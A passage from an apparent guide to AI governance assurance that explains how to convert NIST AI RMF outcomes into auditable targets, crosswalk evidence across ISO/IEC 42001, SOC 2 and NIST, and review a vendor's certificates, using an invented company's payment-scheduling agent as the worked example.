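The NIST framework describes results an organisation should achieve but lets the organisation decide how to achieve them and what would prove it has. A company that wants to use the framework as evidence therefore has to turn NIST's general wording into statements an auditor could find false.

### Four functions and 72 subcategories

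The main part of the framework, called the Core, has four functions, which are divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory briefly describes an outcome. Map 1.5, for example, reads "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented."

| Function | Categories | Subcategories | Subject | Example at the invented company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 6 | 19 | Policies, responsibilities, training, suppliers | Naming the person who answers for the agent |
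| Map | 5 | 18 | The system's purpose, setting and possible effects | Listing who loses money if the agent pays a thief |
| Measure | 4 | 22 | Testing, monitoring and tracking of risks | Sending forged emails to a test copy |
| Manage | 4 | 13 | Decisions about risks, and response to incidents | Holding payments to changed bank accounts |

Govern applies to the whole organisation, while a company can carry out the other three functions separately for each AI system. NIST expects most users to set up governance first, then start with Map and move to Measure or Manage, although it allows any order. Map should give a company enough information to decide early whether to build or deploy the system. The invented company should have used Map to ask whether scheduling payments required an agent, or whether ordinary software could do it under fixed rules.

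The framework can help least with Measure, even though that function has the most subcategories. NIST acknowledges that experts have not agreed on robust ways to measure AI risk and warns that people can oversimplify or game existing measures.

### Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

The framework also lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. Each has its own subcategory under Measure, so the list is easy to use as a test plan.

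| Characteristic | Subcategory | A question about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Measure 2.5 | Does it pay the right amount on day 30 of a run as well as on day 1? |
| Safe | Measure 2.6 | Can it stop before an error costs a customer money? |
| Secure and resilient | Measure 2.7 | Does it resist forged emails? |
| Accountable and transparent | Measure 2.8 | Do suppliers know that they are writing to an AI system? |
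| Explainable and interpretable | Measure 2.9 | Can staff find out why it queried an invoice? |
| Privacy-enhanced | Measure 2.10 | Does it keep sole traders' home addresses private? |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Measure 2.11 | Does it query invoices more often when they are in poor English? |

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other trustworthiness characteristics, and warns that improving one characteristic can weaken another. If the invented company held every payment to a foreign bank account for a week, it would probably stop some fraud, but honest foreign suppliers would wait longer for their money. NIST gives no formula for weighing the two, but asks the company to make the choice openly and be able to justify it.

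### The Playbook and the profiles

The framework's online Playbook suggests actions for each subcategory. NIST describes it as "neither a checklist nor set of steps to be followed in its entirety" and does not even expect users to read all the suggestions. Playbook actions, like SOC 2 points of focus, are not requirements, so it is a mistake for an auditor to report a company for skipping one.

A profile adapts the framework to a particular use, sector or technology. A company can write a profile for its own product, and NIST writes profiles that many organisations can share. A current profile describes how an organisation manages its risks today, and a target profile describes how it wants to manage them. Comparing the two shows the gaps it needs to close.

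The best-known profile is the Generative AI Profile, NIST AI 600-1, which NIST released on 26 July 2024. It lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and suggests actions for them under the framework's subcategories. Three of the risks are particularly relevant to the invented company: confabulation, which is confidently stated false output, such as an invoice number that doesn't exist; information security, which includes instructions hidden in emails; and reliance on components from other firms.

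The profile is more specific than the framework. The framework's Measure 2.7 only calls for an organisation to evaluate and document security and resilience, whereas the profile suggests red-team tests with attacks such as prompt manipulation. But the profile's actions are suggestions, and most of them concern the content a model produces. The invented company has to work out how they apply to an agent that schedules payments.

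### Why "compliant with the NIST framework" has no fixed meaning

NIST lets organisations choose which of the framework's 72 subcategories to apply, and no official assessor checks whether they follow it. A company that writes a one-page policy for each of six subcategories could therefore claim to follow the framework, as could one that applies all 72 and tests its systems every month. I.S. Partners' *NIST AI RMF*, a page from a firm that sells compliance services, suggests self-assessment as one way to demonstrate adherence.

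The framework also doesn't set a pass mark or prescribe a risk tolerance, the amount of risk an organisation is prepared to bear. The closest it comes is to advise that development and deployment should stop safely when a system presents unacceptable risks, for instance because severe harm is already occurring. Much of the wording is also open to interpretation. Several subcategories call for something to happen "regularly", which could mean daily or once a year.

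Even a company that applied the whole framework would not have shown that doing so made its AI system safer. When NIST published version 1.0, it left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future work.

The invented company could make a much more informative claim:

> On 1 December 2026 we applied 24 subcategories of version 1.0 to our accounts-payable agent. We met 19 of the 24 targets we had set. The attached profile lists every target and the five gaps.

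A customer may think the targets are too low, but can at least read them.

### From outcomes to testable statements

The company should begin by choosing the subcategories that address its worst risks. It should also record why it left others out, as it does for ISO/IEC 42001 controls in the Statement of Applicability. For example, it might wrongly exclude Measure 2.2, which concerns evaluations involving human subjects, by overlooking the fraud drills it runs on its own employees. The company should not leave out a risk without comment because it is hard to measure, since Measure 1.1 calls for documenting the risks that a company will not or cannot measure.

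The next step is to write the current and target profiles. NIST prescribes no format, but the *NIST AI RMF Profile Template* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls for a description of the system, its key capabilities, expected conditions of use and anything out of scope. The invented company can take most of this from its ISO/IEC 42001 scope statement.

Each target should be a testable statement, which specifies who does what, how often, in which cases and what result counts as a pass. A good check is whether two auditors with the same records would reach the same answer. Each statement also needs an owner and a list of evidence. Three rows of the company's profile might look like this:

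| Subcategory | Current state | Target | Owner and evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.6: inventory of AI systems | The inventory includes the agent but not the support chatbot | The inventory includes every AI system that can read customers' data, and the owner compares it with software bills each quarter | IT manager; inventory and signed comparisons | Add the chatbot by 31 January |
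| Map 3.5: human oversight | A person approves payments above $10,000, but nobody has checked whether approvers notice errors | Twice a year the owner puts 20 faulty test invoices in the approval queue, and approvers reject at least 19 | Finance manager; test invoices and decisions | Run the first test by 28 February |
| Measure 3.3: reporting problems and appealing | Suppliers can reply only to the agent | Every email from the agent gives a staff phone number, and staff answer 95% of complaints within two working days | Head of support; sample emails and complaint log | Add the number by 15 January |

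The company should keep each gap listed in the profile until somebody has checked the fix. A date and an owner are more useful than a label such as "partially implemented", which can stay accurate for years. A target profile with no gaps on the first day is suspicious, because the company may only have written down what it already did.

### A worked example from Measure

Under Measure 2.3, an organisation should measure an AI system's performance and show the result "for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)". For the invented company, an important measure is how often the agent accepts forged bank details.

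The company first needs a pass mark. To stay within its limit of 0.2 misdirected payments a year, given 50 forged requests and employees who wrongly release one in 20, it needs an agent that accepts at most 0.2 ÷ (50 × 0.05) = 8% of them. Its earlier test of 100 emails was too small to rule out a higher rate. If the company sends 200 emails and the agent accepts no more than eight, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval stays just below 8%. The company writes:

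> Before each release, a tester who did not work on it sends 200 forged requests to a test copy with the live agent's settings. In 100 of the tests, the copy starts with a saved history of at least ten days' work. The company does not release a version that accepts more than eight of the 200 forged requests.

The owner is the test manager. The evidence is the emails, the agent's responses, the version numbers and the release decision. An auditor can pick five releases, recount the failures from the saved responses and compare the test settings with the live ones.

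Suppose a new version accepts six of the 200 forged requests, so it passes. The auditor recounts them and finds that five came from the 100 tests with a long history. Five failures in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 11%, which is too high. If most real forgeries also arrive late in a run, the combined figure of six in 200 makes the agent look safer than it is. The company records a gap and looks up when last year's 50 forged requests arrived. In the meantime, it tightens the statement so that all 200 tests start with a long history.

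The engineers could also spoil the test by adjusting the agent's instructions until it recognised these particular 200 emails. The tester should therefore keep the emails from the engineers and replace some before each release.

NIST has begun to offer more help with designing such tests. Its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) was open for comment until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the draft sets out a four-stage method for building evaluations around an organisation's own objectives. The invented company would still have to choose those objectives, such as the 8% limit.

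### A worked example from Manage

Manage 2.4 concerns switching off or overriding an AI system whose behaviour is inconsistent with its intended use. The mechanisms have to be "in place and applied", and the responsibilities "assigned and understood". A stop button satisfies only the first of these four conditions. Shutting down undesired activity is also among the ten voluntary practices in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026).

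The invented company writes:

> At any hour, on-call staff can within ten minutes stop all runs and freeze every payment that the agent has scheduled but the bank has not yet sent. They must do both if the agent misdirects two payments within 24 hours or acts outside its permissions. The company practises this every quarter without warning the on-call staff.

The owner is the head of operations, and the evidence consists of the on-call rota, the drill records and the agent's log.

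In the first drill, on a Sunday in October, an engineer stops all 40 runs in six minutes. But 31 payments worth $118,000 are still scheduled at the bank, because stopping the agent doesn't cancel them. Only finance staff can freeze those payments, and nobody from finance is on call at weekends. The company records the drill as failed, adds a finance employee to the rota and repeats the drill in November.

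An auditor can compare the time of the stop command with the agent's last logged action. The auditor might also ask another on-call engineer what would make them stop the agent. If the engineer says "I'd phone my manager first", the company has assigned the responsibility without making sure that staff understand it.

### Using the statements as audit criteria

Internal auditors can use the target profile almost immediately, since ISO's auditing guidelines let them take criteria from an organisation's own policies. Once top management has approved the profile, auditors can report an unmet target as they would any other finding. The auditor must not own any of the statements under audit. Under Measure 1.3, regular assessments should similarly involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers.

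Under the AICPA's attestation standards, an accountant can give an opinion only if the criteria are relevant, objective, measurable and complete, and the report's readers can obtain them. NIST's outcomes are relevant to AI risk, and anyone can download them. Their main weakness is measurability, because two competent accountants could disagree about whether a company evaluates safety "regularly".

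The invented company's testable statements solve that problem but create others. The company wrote them, so it may have chosen easy targets, which would make them less objective. It also selected the subcategories. If it had left out Measure 2.7, on security, its criteria would omit the risk its customers worry about most, and an accountant should refuse to treat them as complete. The accountant also has to make sure readers can see the statements, for example by attaching them to the report. In July 2026, NIST released draft templates for public-facing AI documentation, which could help the company present information about the agent itself.

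With suitable criteria, the accountant could give an opinion on whether the company met the 24 attached statements, in all material respects, between two dates. A careful accountant would not sign an opinion that the company "complies with NIST".

Regulators will examine some customers too. The OCC, a US banking regulator, has given its examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI, including in payments (OCC, 2026). It has sections on testing, auditability, vendor risk, and internal audit and independent challenge. A bank that used the invented company's agent might therefore ask for the drill records as well as the policy behind them.

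### Where the framework stands in December 2026

Version 1.0 of the framework is still current and is the only version on NIST's own pages, although some websites report that version 2.0 is out. Some of the confusion may come from NIST's separate Cybersecurity Framework, which has reached version 2.0. Under NIST's numbering rules, a minor revision of the AI framework would be version 1.1, and only a major one would change the first number. NIST will update the Playbook after it finishes revising the framework.

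The revision could affect the subcategories a company has chosen. NIST has to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among others, and the heading of the Govern 3 category contains those words. If NIST deletes that category, it might renumber the later ones. The invented company should therefore copy the full wording of each subcategory into its profile, along with the version number, so that an auditor can still tell what "Govern 6.1" meant in 2026.

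A profile for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, is at a very early stage, so an operator can't yet use it as audit criteria. Sheh and Stanley (2026) published a concept note for it on 7 April in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, and NIST's menu still listed only that note at the end of September.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, NIST IR 8596 (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is further along. NIST published a preliminary draft and took comments until 30 January 2026. It planned to follow with an initial public draft during 2026, so a company should check the project page for the latest version before citing it.

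The Cyber AI Profile adapts the Cybersecurity Framework, not the AI Risk Management Framework. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The invented company could use it when deciding how to protect the agent's credentials or prepare for emails that criminals forge with AI. Both frameworks have a function called Govern, so the company's records should state which framework each reference comes from.

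## Using the same evidence for all three

The invented company's ISO auditor, its accountant and whoever audits its NIST profile will ask for many of the same records, so it makes sense to keep each record once and show it to all three. But a release ticket that satisfies one of them may not satisfy another, so the company needs to know how far the requirements overlap. Most companies use a crosswalk to check this.

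### What a match can mean

To make a crosswalk, someone who knows both documents compares their provisions pair by pair and records which are related. In *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) advise mappers to write down first who will use the mapping and why, and to have other experts review a sample. They also warn that many mappings record that two provisions are related but not how. Anyone who uses such a mapping still has to read both documents.

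A more informative kind of mapping uses five relations from set theory. The last column below shows what each one means in practice for a company that has evidence for provision A and wants to reuse it for provision B.

| A's relation to B | Meaning | Does evidence for A cover B? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | A and B have the same content | Yes, for the same period and scope |
| Superset of | A contains all of B and more | Yes, for the same period and scope |
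| Subset of | B contains all of A and more | Only in part |
| Intersects with | A and B overlap, and each has something the other lacks | Only in part, and somebody has to work out which part |
| No relationship | A and B do not overlap | No |

Suppose provision A requires a company to keep logs for 90 days, and provision B requires it to keep them for 90 days and protect them from alteration. Evidence for B also covers A, but a company with evidence only for A still has to show that nobody can edit the logs.

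The relation can also depend on what the mapper compares. Scarfone and colleagues discuss two NIST sentences about credentials that are almost identical, except that one has "users" where the other has "individuals". The sentences only intersect if the mapper compares their wording, but they are equal in meaning if the two words refer to the same people. A mapper can also compare the results of carrying out each provision, which is probably the most useful basis for an audit.

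### Counting the matches

In NIST's crosswalk from its AI framework to ISO/IEC 42001, all 72 subcategories have at least one match, and all 38 Annex A controls appear somewhere. But NIST worked from the final draft of the standard and did not record the type of each match.

Some of the matches are surprising. NIST matches its outcome on evaluating security (Measure 2.7) to seven ISO controls, but not to the control on verification and validation, which covers testing. It matches the AI inventory (Govern 1.6) only to the controls on resources. The table omits clause 4.2, on the needs of interested parties, and clause 6.3, on planning changes, so a company that built its ISO file from this table alone would miss both.

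Other mappers get very different totals. The Art of Service, a compliance vendor, matches nine ISO/IEC 42001 controls to 11 parts of the NIST framework and puts the coverage at 18%. The two mappers evidently used different rules, and a reader who doesn't know those rules can't learn much from a coverage percentage.

SOC 2 is harder to connect to the other two. NIST's *American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) 2017 Trust Services Criteria Crosswalk* links the SOC 2 criteria to NIST's Privacy Framework, not to its AI framework. To connect all three documents, a company can use a hub, which is a catalogue of controls that each document has been mapped to separately. The Secure Controls Framework promotes its own catalogue as such a hub. According to grcengclub's *SCF API Reference*, the catalogue links to 249 frameworks.

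The figures below are counts of the five set relations in the hub's tables. They come from Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) ISO 42001:2024* (2026) and its companion tables, *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AT 100-1* (2026) and *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) AICPA 2017 Trust Services Criteria (TSC)* (2026).

| Provisions counted | Intersects with | Subset of | Equal | No relationship |
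|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, clauses 1 to 6.3 | 160 | 20 | 0 | 6 |
| NIST AI RMF, Govern 1 to Govern 3.2 | 64 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| SOC 2, availability criteria A1.1 and A1.2 | 38 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Almost nine in ten of these matches (262 of 296) are "intersects with". The six entries without a match are headings and preliminary clauses. The only "equal" among the 296 is for the heading of Govern 3. Some SOC 2 points of focus, such as forecasting capacity, are also marked "equal", but points of focus are optional.

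Scarfone and colleagues recommend set relations for documents whose provisions are mostly equal or contained in one another, with few partial overlaps. ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and the NIST framework clearly don't fit that description, so another style in the same guide, which records how one provision helps to achieve another, may suit them better. In that style, a test with forged emails is an "example of" evaluating an agent's security because it is one possible way to do so, and assessing risks "precedes" choosing controls because a company must assess its risks first.

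A hub can also suggest links that don't exist, because two provisions can each overlap a third without overlapping each other. The Secure Controls Framework's control on risk assessment intersects with ISO clause 6.1.2, NIST's Govern 1.5 and SOC 2's A1.2, which covers backups, recovery and protection against hazards such as fire. The invented company's assessment of forged bank details is good evidence for clause 6.1.2, but the accountant can't use it as evidence of protection against fire.

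*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) explains why such tables can mislead. The documents differ in legal status, what they govern and what they mean by risk, and a table of matching controls hides these differences. Dhiman compares ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework with the EU AI Act, but the argument also applies to SOC 2, which covers one service and the risks to the promises its provider has made. Dhiman still recommends keeping a single library of controls and evidence. That is sensible if the company records separately what each reader needs from it.

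### Ten records and their three readers

The matrix below lists ten of the invented company's records. Each cell gives the provisions the record supports and what the reader would probably still want added. The SOC 2 references are to the AICPA's criteria, where the prefix PI marks processing integrity. The last column assumes the auditor uses the company's NIST profile as criteria.

| Record | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | NIST AI RMF |
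|---|---|---|---|
| AI inventory | A.4.2. Add the data, tools and people behind each system | CC6.1. Add proof that the list is complete | Govern 1.6. Add the support chatbot |
| Risk register | 6.1.2, 8.2. Add a manager's approval of the residual risk (6.1.3) | CC3.2. Link each risk to a promise to customers | Map 5.1, Manage 1.2. Add the test data behind each estimate |
| Impact assessment | 6.1.4, 8.4, A.5.2 to A.5.5. Add an update for each new permission | No direct criterion. Useful background for CC3.2 | Map 1.1, Map 5.1. Add feedback from suppliers |
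| Access review | A.3.2, loosely. Add who may change the agent | CC6.2, CC6.3. Add every review in the period, and proof that staff removed old access | Measure 2.7, in part. Add a test that tries to misuse the agent's credentials |
| Model-change ticket | 6.3, A.6.2.5. Add a check that the impact assessment still holds | CC8.1. Add a complete list of the period's changes | Manage 3.2, Manage 4.1. Add test results from before and after the change |
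| Test report | A.6.2.4. Add the reason for the pass mark | CC8.1, PI1.2. Add proof that the test came before the release | Measure 2.3, 2.5 and 2.7. Add the limits of the result, such as English-only emails |
| Monitoring log | 9.1, A.6.2.6, A.6.2.8. Add what managers concluded from it | CC7.2. Add the alerts and who dealt with them | Measure 2.4. Add a comparison with the test results |
| Incident record | 10.2, A.8.4. Add the cause and a later check of the fix | CC7.3 to CC7.5. Add a list of all incidents in the period | Manage 4.3. Add proof that the company told the affected suppliers |
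| Supplier review | A.10.3. Add who is responsible for what (A.10.2) | CC9.2. Add follow-up on exceptions in the provider's report | Govern 6.1, Manage 3.1. Add a fallback in case the model fails (Govern 6.2) |
| Training record | 7.2, A.4.6. Add evidence of skill, such as drill results | CC1.4. Add everyone who held the role during the period | Govern 2.2. Add training on AI risks, including for partners |

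The access review is the weakest ISO entry because none of the 38 controls in ISO/IEC 42001 is specifically about access. Open Security Architecture lists 180 matches between the standard and a catalogue of security controls, but it matches account management only to the control on roles and responsibilities. A company already certified to ISO/IEC 27001 would normally show its access reviews to the auditor for that standard instead.

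The same ticket can lead to three different findings. The accountant reports an exception under CC8.1 for the change that the on-call engineer approved alone on 14 March. The ISO auditor may record a nonconformity because the company broke its own release procedure, but will also check what the company did next. If the ticket links to an analysis of the cause and to the later change in the release software, it is good evidence for clause 10.2, on corrective action. The auditor of the NIST profile finds that the company missed its target under Measure 2.3, because nobody sent the 200 forged requests before the release.

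### Where the overlap is strong

The best areas for reusing evidence are governance, supplier management, incidents and change, because all three documents address how a company works in these areas. For example, if top management reviews the agent's test results and refuses to raise its payment limit, the minutes are evidence for ISO's management review, SOC 2's control environment criteria, and NIST's Govern 2.3, which covers executives' responsibility for decisions about AI risk.

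NIST matches Govern 6.1, Govern 6.2 and Manage 3.1 to the same two ISO controls on suppliers, A.10.2 and A.10.3, and SOC 2 covers suppliers in CC9.2. The invented company can therefore keep one file on its model provider, with the contract, the provider's SOC 2 report, the yearly review and the tests of each new model version. The file should also include a plan in case the model fails, because Govern 6.2 calls for one and a review of the provider's paperwork might not produce it.

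The three overlap almost as well on incidents and changes, but the company has to fill two gaps in NIST's crosswalk. The crosswalk does not match Manage 4.3, NIST's outcome on communicating incidents, to ISO control A.8.4, which covers nearly the same subject. It also leaves out ISO's clause 6.3 on planning changes, although Manage 4.1 mentions change management.

### What each document adds

ISO/IEC 42001 is the only one of the three under which an outside auditor routinely checks that a company has formally assessed its system's effects on society. The NIST framework also covers these effects, and NIST matches the ISO control on societal impacts to more than ten of the framework's subcategories, but nobody has to check a company's work against them. SOC 2 has no equivalent criterion. If the agent's cautious settings delayed payments to small suppliers across a region, the accountant would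 have no reason to object unless the company had promised its customers something about prompt payment.

A SOC 2 Type 2 report adds a description of the auditor's tests of how controls operated over a period, with the results. ISO auditors also examine samples of past records, but only the SOC 2 report shows customers detailed results, such as that 24 of 25 changes had a second engineer's approval.

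The NIST framework goes furthest in measuring how trustworthy the AI system itself is. NIST matches its outcome on fairness (Measure 2.11) only to the ISO controls on assessing impacts, and a company could complete an impact assessment by writing that the agent "may treat some suppliers unfairly". To meet the NIST outcome, the company would have to evaluate the problem, for example by sending the agent 200 pairs of invoices that differ only in the quality of their English and counting how many it queries in each group. If the agent queried 24 of the poorly written invoices and eight of the others, it would be querying the poorly written ones three times as often. The ISO auditor and the accountant might not ask for this test, but both could use the result.

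### Treating a shared topic as a shared requirement

Suppose the agent pays $9,400 to a thief. Staff notice within an hour, stop the agent and recover the money by evening. The incident record gives the time of each step, which is strong evidence for CC7.4, the SOC 2 criterion on responding to incidents. The record is also relevant to the other two frameworks but doesn't satisfy either. Nobody told the real supplier why the payment was late, which the company should have done under NIST's Manage 4.3, and the ISO auditor would ask whether the company's communication plan under A.8.4 covered suppliers.

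Crosswalks that match controls by subject make this mistake more likely. Open Security Architecture matches A.8.4 to eight security controls on incident response, including staff training and drills, though A.8.4 is about communicating incidents. A company could run excellent drills and still have no plan for telling anyone outside the company about an incident. To avoid the mistake, whoever fills in the matrix should read the original provision for each match, then write a sentence stating what the record proves.

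### Reusing evidence from the wrong period or scope

An access review dated 28 June may be good evidence for an ISO auditor who visits in October. But the invented company's SOC 2 period starts on 1 July, so the accountant can't use the review to show that the control operated during that period. The accountant also can't rely on the 25 changes of bank details that the ISO auditor traced in October, because the SOC 2 sample has to come from the full year to June.

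Scope causes similar problems. ATPI (2025), a travel company, has published a Type 2 report that covers one booking system and only two of the five categories, security and availability. Its tests would prove nothing about an AI assistant on a different system, or about the accuracy of bookings. At the invented company, a test report on last month's version of the agent doesn't cover this month's, and training records from headquarters don't cover the engineers in the second office.

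The company can prevent most of these errors by labelling every record with the system and version, the office, and the dates it covers. The file's creation date is not enough, because a report written on 5 July might describe tests from May.

### Letting software mark a control as met because a document exists

Many companies keep their evidence in compliance software that links each control to several frameworks. In *AI Trust OS* (2026), a design for such a system, a single automated check can update the coverage shown for SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and several other frameworks at once.

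*The Amplifier Effect* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) examines two EU-funded platforms that copy a user's answer, and the document attached to it, to every related question. The platforms also follow chains, so if question A is related to B and B to C, an answer to A also reaches C. If each question has on average three related questions in every other framework, one answer produces 1 + 3 × (4 − 1) = 10 claims across four frameworks. In one example, a user attaches a security scan that covered only one of a product's three components, and four claims inherit the mistake without any warning. The paper analyses the software's design and does not measure how often users make such mistakes.

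With three frameworks, the same formula gives 1 + 3 × 2 = 7 claims. Suppose the invented company uploads its procedure for phoning suppliers, and the software marks seven requirements as met. When the internal auditor checked 40 released payments, two had no record of a call. Employees had not always followed the procedure, and nobody could have learned that from the uploaded document.

Automated checks of real settings and logs are better evidence than uploaded documents. Kekatos and colleagues note that these checks work well for technical controls, such as access settings, but poorly for organisational ones, such as training. For example, software could confirm that the payment system holds every payment to a changed account, but could not easily check whether the employee who phoned the supplier asked the right questions.

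AI can help draw up the matches, but it doesn't remove the problem. In *AspisAI* (2026), a language model proposes links between standards, and a program with fixed rules accepts or rejects them. The same proposal always gets the same result, which makes the program's decisions easier to check. But if the rules required only an attached document, the program would accept the phone procedure every time.

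The company should therefore record separately, for each requirement, whether it has a written procedure, whether staff follow it, and who last tested that and for which period. A named person should approve each reuse of the evidence, but the software should automatically apply a failure to every requirement that relies on the same evidence. *AI Trust OS* does this by creating a task for every requirement that a failed check affects. If the phone calls stop, the company should review all seven claims that relied on them.

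## How a buyer's security review should read certificates and reports

A customer considering the invented company's agent will see very little of the company's evidence. It will probably receive a one-page certificate, a long SOC 2 report and some questionnaire answers, and someone on its security team will have a few days to read them. A sale can depend on that reading, since some organisations use SOC reports to decide whether to start or continue doing business with a supplier, according to KPMG's *Beyond compliance*.

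Suppose a chain of garden centres wants to buy the agent in September 2027. By then the invented company has its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, its first SOC 2 Type 2 report and its NIST profile.

### Intake, risk tier and questionnaire

A large company's review usually starts with an intake form. The garden centres' finance department writes down what data the agent will see, what it can do without approval and how hard it would be to replace. The reviewer uses these answers to assign the product a risk tier, which determines how thorough the review should be. A tool that only read invoices might go in the middle tier, but an agent that can send money belongs in the top one. The garden centres make about 60 payments a week, averaging $3,800. If nobody checked the agent's payments against the bank statement until the end of the week, up to $228,000 could go to the wrong accounts before anyone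 noticed.

The next step is the questionnaire. Many buyers write their own, so suppliers spend a lot of time answering slightly different versions of the same questions. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, offers a standard questionnaire for AI, called AI-CAIQ, which suppliers answer about themselves. Its questions are based on the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls in 18 domains.

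The matrix also covers what buyers should do. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) advises them to obtain a provider's audit report or certification, look for gaps that matter to their own use, and raise concerns. Buyers should also ask for evidence of AI-specific controls, evaluate the provider's own suppliers, and track whether the provider fixes critical findings. The garden centres could do all of this with the documents they are about to receive.

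A completed questionnaire is weak evidence by itself because the supplier wrote the answers and ticking "yes" takes no effort. The reviewer can still use it to find contradictions. If the supplier says that a second engineer approves every change to the agent, but its SOC 2 report lists a change that no second engineer approved, the reviewer can ask about that change.

### Reading a certificate

The reviewer should read an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in this order:

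1. **Issuer.** The reviewer finds the certification body's own website independently, not through a link on the certificate, and confirms there or by email that it issued this certificate.
2. **Accreditation mark.** The mark should belong to a recognised accreditation body, whose public list should show that the issuer is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 in particular.
3. **Scope.** The reviewer compares the wording with the product on the order form, including its powers.
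4. **Dates.** The certificate should be in force, and the company should have passed any surveillance audit that has fallen due.
5. **Version of the Statement of Applicability.** The reviewer asks for that version and reads the exclusions first.

The first two checks take minutes, and if they show that a certificate is fake, the review can end there. Emailing the issuer is more reliable than searching the IAF CertSearch database, because the database is incomplete.

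The invented company's certificate passes both. A certification body accredited for the standard issued it in February 2027, and the first surveillance audit isn't due until February 2028. The scope names the agent and its authority to schedule payments of up to $10,000 each without approval. But the company's sales team has offered the garden centres a limit of $25,000, so that their finance staff don't have to approve larger orders of plants. The certificate doesn't cover an agent with the higher limit.

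The Statement of Applicability excludes data preparation because the company does not train or fine-tune the model. That is a sensible reason, and the reviewer can check it against the sales material. If the company claimed in its brochure that the agent "learns from your past invoices", the reviewer should ask which statement is right.

### Reading a SOC 2 report

A SOC 2 report is much longer, and many readers stop at the opinion. The garden centres' reviewer could read it in this order:

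| Part | What to check | What the invented company's report contains |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Who signed it, and whether it is unmodified | Unmodified, from a licensed CPA firm |
| Period and categories | How old the tests are, and which promises they cover | 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2027; security and processing integrity |
| System description | Whether it matches the product on offer | Payments of up to $10,000 without approval, not $25,000 |
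| Carve-outs | Which suppliers the accountant did not test | The model provider |
| Exceptions | Which controls failed, how often and with what harm | One change in 25 lacked a second engineer's approval |
| Customer duties | What the buyer has to do for the controls to work | Correct phone numbers, notice of leavers, weekly comparison with the bank statement |

The report does not cover the confidentiality category, so the accountant did not assess how the company protects the prices the garden centres pay for plants. The reviewer may decide that a contract clause is enough.

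The tests ended on 30 June and it is now September. Companies often cover such a gap with a "bridge letter", in which management states that nothing important has changed since the period ended. The accountant does not check the letter, so the reviewer should treat it like an answer in the questionnaire.

The exception needs more thought than its size suggests, because one failure in a random sample of 25 is compatible with a true rate of about one in five, or almost 50 of the year's 240 changes. The accountant also compared the author and approver of all 240 changes and found no other case, but the report mentions only the sample, so a reviewer would have to ask to learn this.

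A test with no exceptions can also mislead. If a control is meant to operate only after a security incident and no incident happened that year, the accountant had nothing to test, and the report should state this. The reviewer then knows that the company wrote an incident procedure, but not whether its staff can follow it during an incident.

The customer duties are jobs the garden centres have to do, but they are easy to skip because they read like standard legal text. Somebody has to be responsible for the list of suppliers' phone numbers, and it should not be the person who can also instruct the agent. If nobody will take the job, the garden centres are not ready to use the agent, however good the report is.

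### Reading a claim about the NIST framework

When a vendor claims to follow the NIST AI RMF, the reviewer should ask first for the profile, then for the evidence behind two or three of its targets, and finally for the name and position of whoever judged them. The reviewer should give no weight to a "NIST AI RMF compliant" badge without a profile.

The invented company does have a profile. In December 2026 it applied 24 subcategories to the agent, met 19 of its targets and listed five gaps. The reviewer checks that the 24 include Measure 2.7, on security, then opens the test report on forged emails to see which version of the agent the company tested and how many forgeries that version accepted.

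The profile is the company's assessment of itself, and it is nine months old. The deadlines for closing three of the gaps it lists passed in January and February. To close one of them, the company had to test whether the people who approve large payments notice faulty invoices. Unless it ran that test, the garden centres do not know how much approval protects them.

### Five follow-up questions

The reviewer now has enough to write a short list of questions that the company cannot answer with a "yes". These five would suit the garden centres:

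1. You have offered us a payment limit of $25,000. Which assessments and tests have you repeated at that limit, and what did your certification body reply when you told it about the change?
2. What have you changed in the agent's permissions, instructions or model since 30 June, and has it sent any customer's money to the wrong account in that time?
3. Which model version will our agent run on, how many forged requests did it accept in your last test, and which exceptions did you find in the model provider's own SOC 2 report?
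4. On 14 March an engineer approved a change alone. How many other changes did the accountant check for this, and can you show us that the software now blocks it?
5. Which of the five gaps in your NIST profile have you closed, who checked the fixes, and how many faulty invoices did your approvers catch?

A good answer comes with a dated record. For the fourth question, this could be a screen recording of an engineer trying and failing to approve their own change. The reviewer should worry about a reply that restates the policy or cites the certificate on a point it does not cover.

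"We haven't done that yet" can be an acceptable answer. If the company has not tested the agent at the higher limit, the garden centres can buy it with a $10,000 limit and keep approving larger payments themselves until the test results arrive.

### Contract terms and renewal

Some answers should go into the contract, because a promise in an email is hard to enforce and the next SOC 2 examination may ignore it. The garden centres might ask for the following terms:

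- The company phones the supplier before it pays a changed bank account.
- It gives 30 days' notice before it expands the agent's permissions, and tells the garden centres promptly when it changes the model.
- It reports a qualified opinion, a suspended certificate or a misdirected payment within a fixed time.
- The garden centres may send forged emails to a test copy of the agent once a year.
- The company refunds payments that it releases without a phone call.

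A supplier with 40 customers may resist writing different terms for each. If the reviewer can get only two of these terms, the refund and the notice of new permissions are probably the most useful. The refund gives the company a financial reason to make the calls, and the garden centres will know from the notice when their review is out of date.

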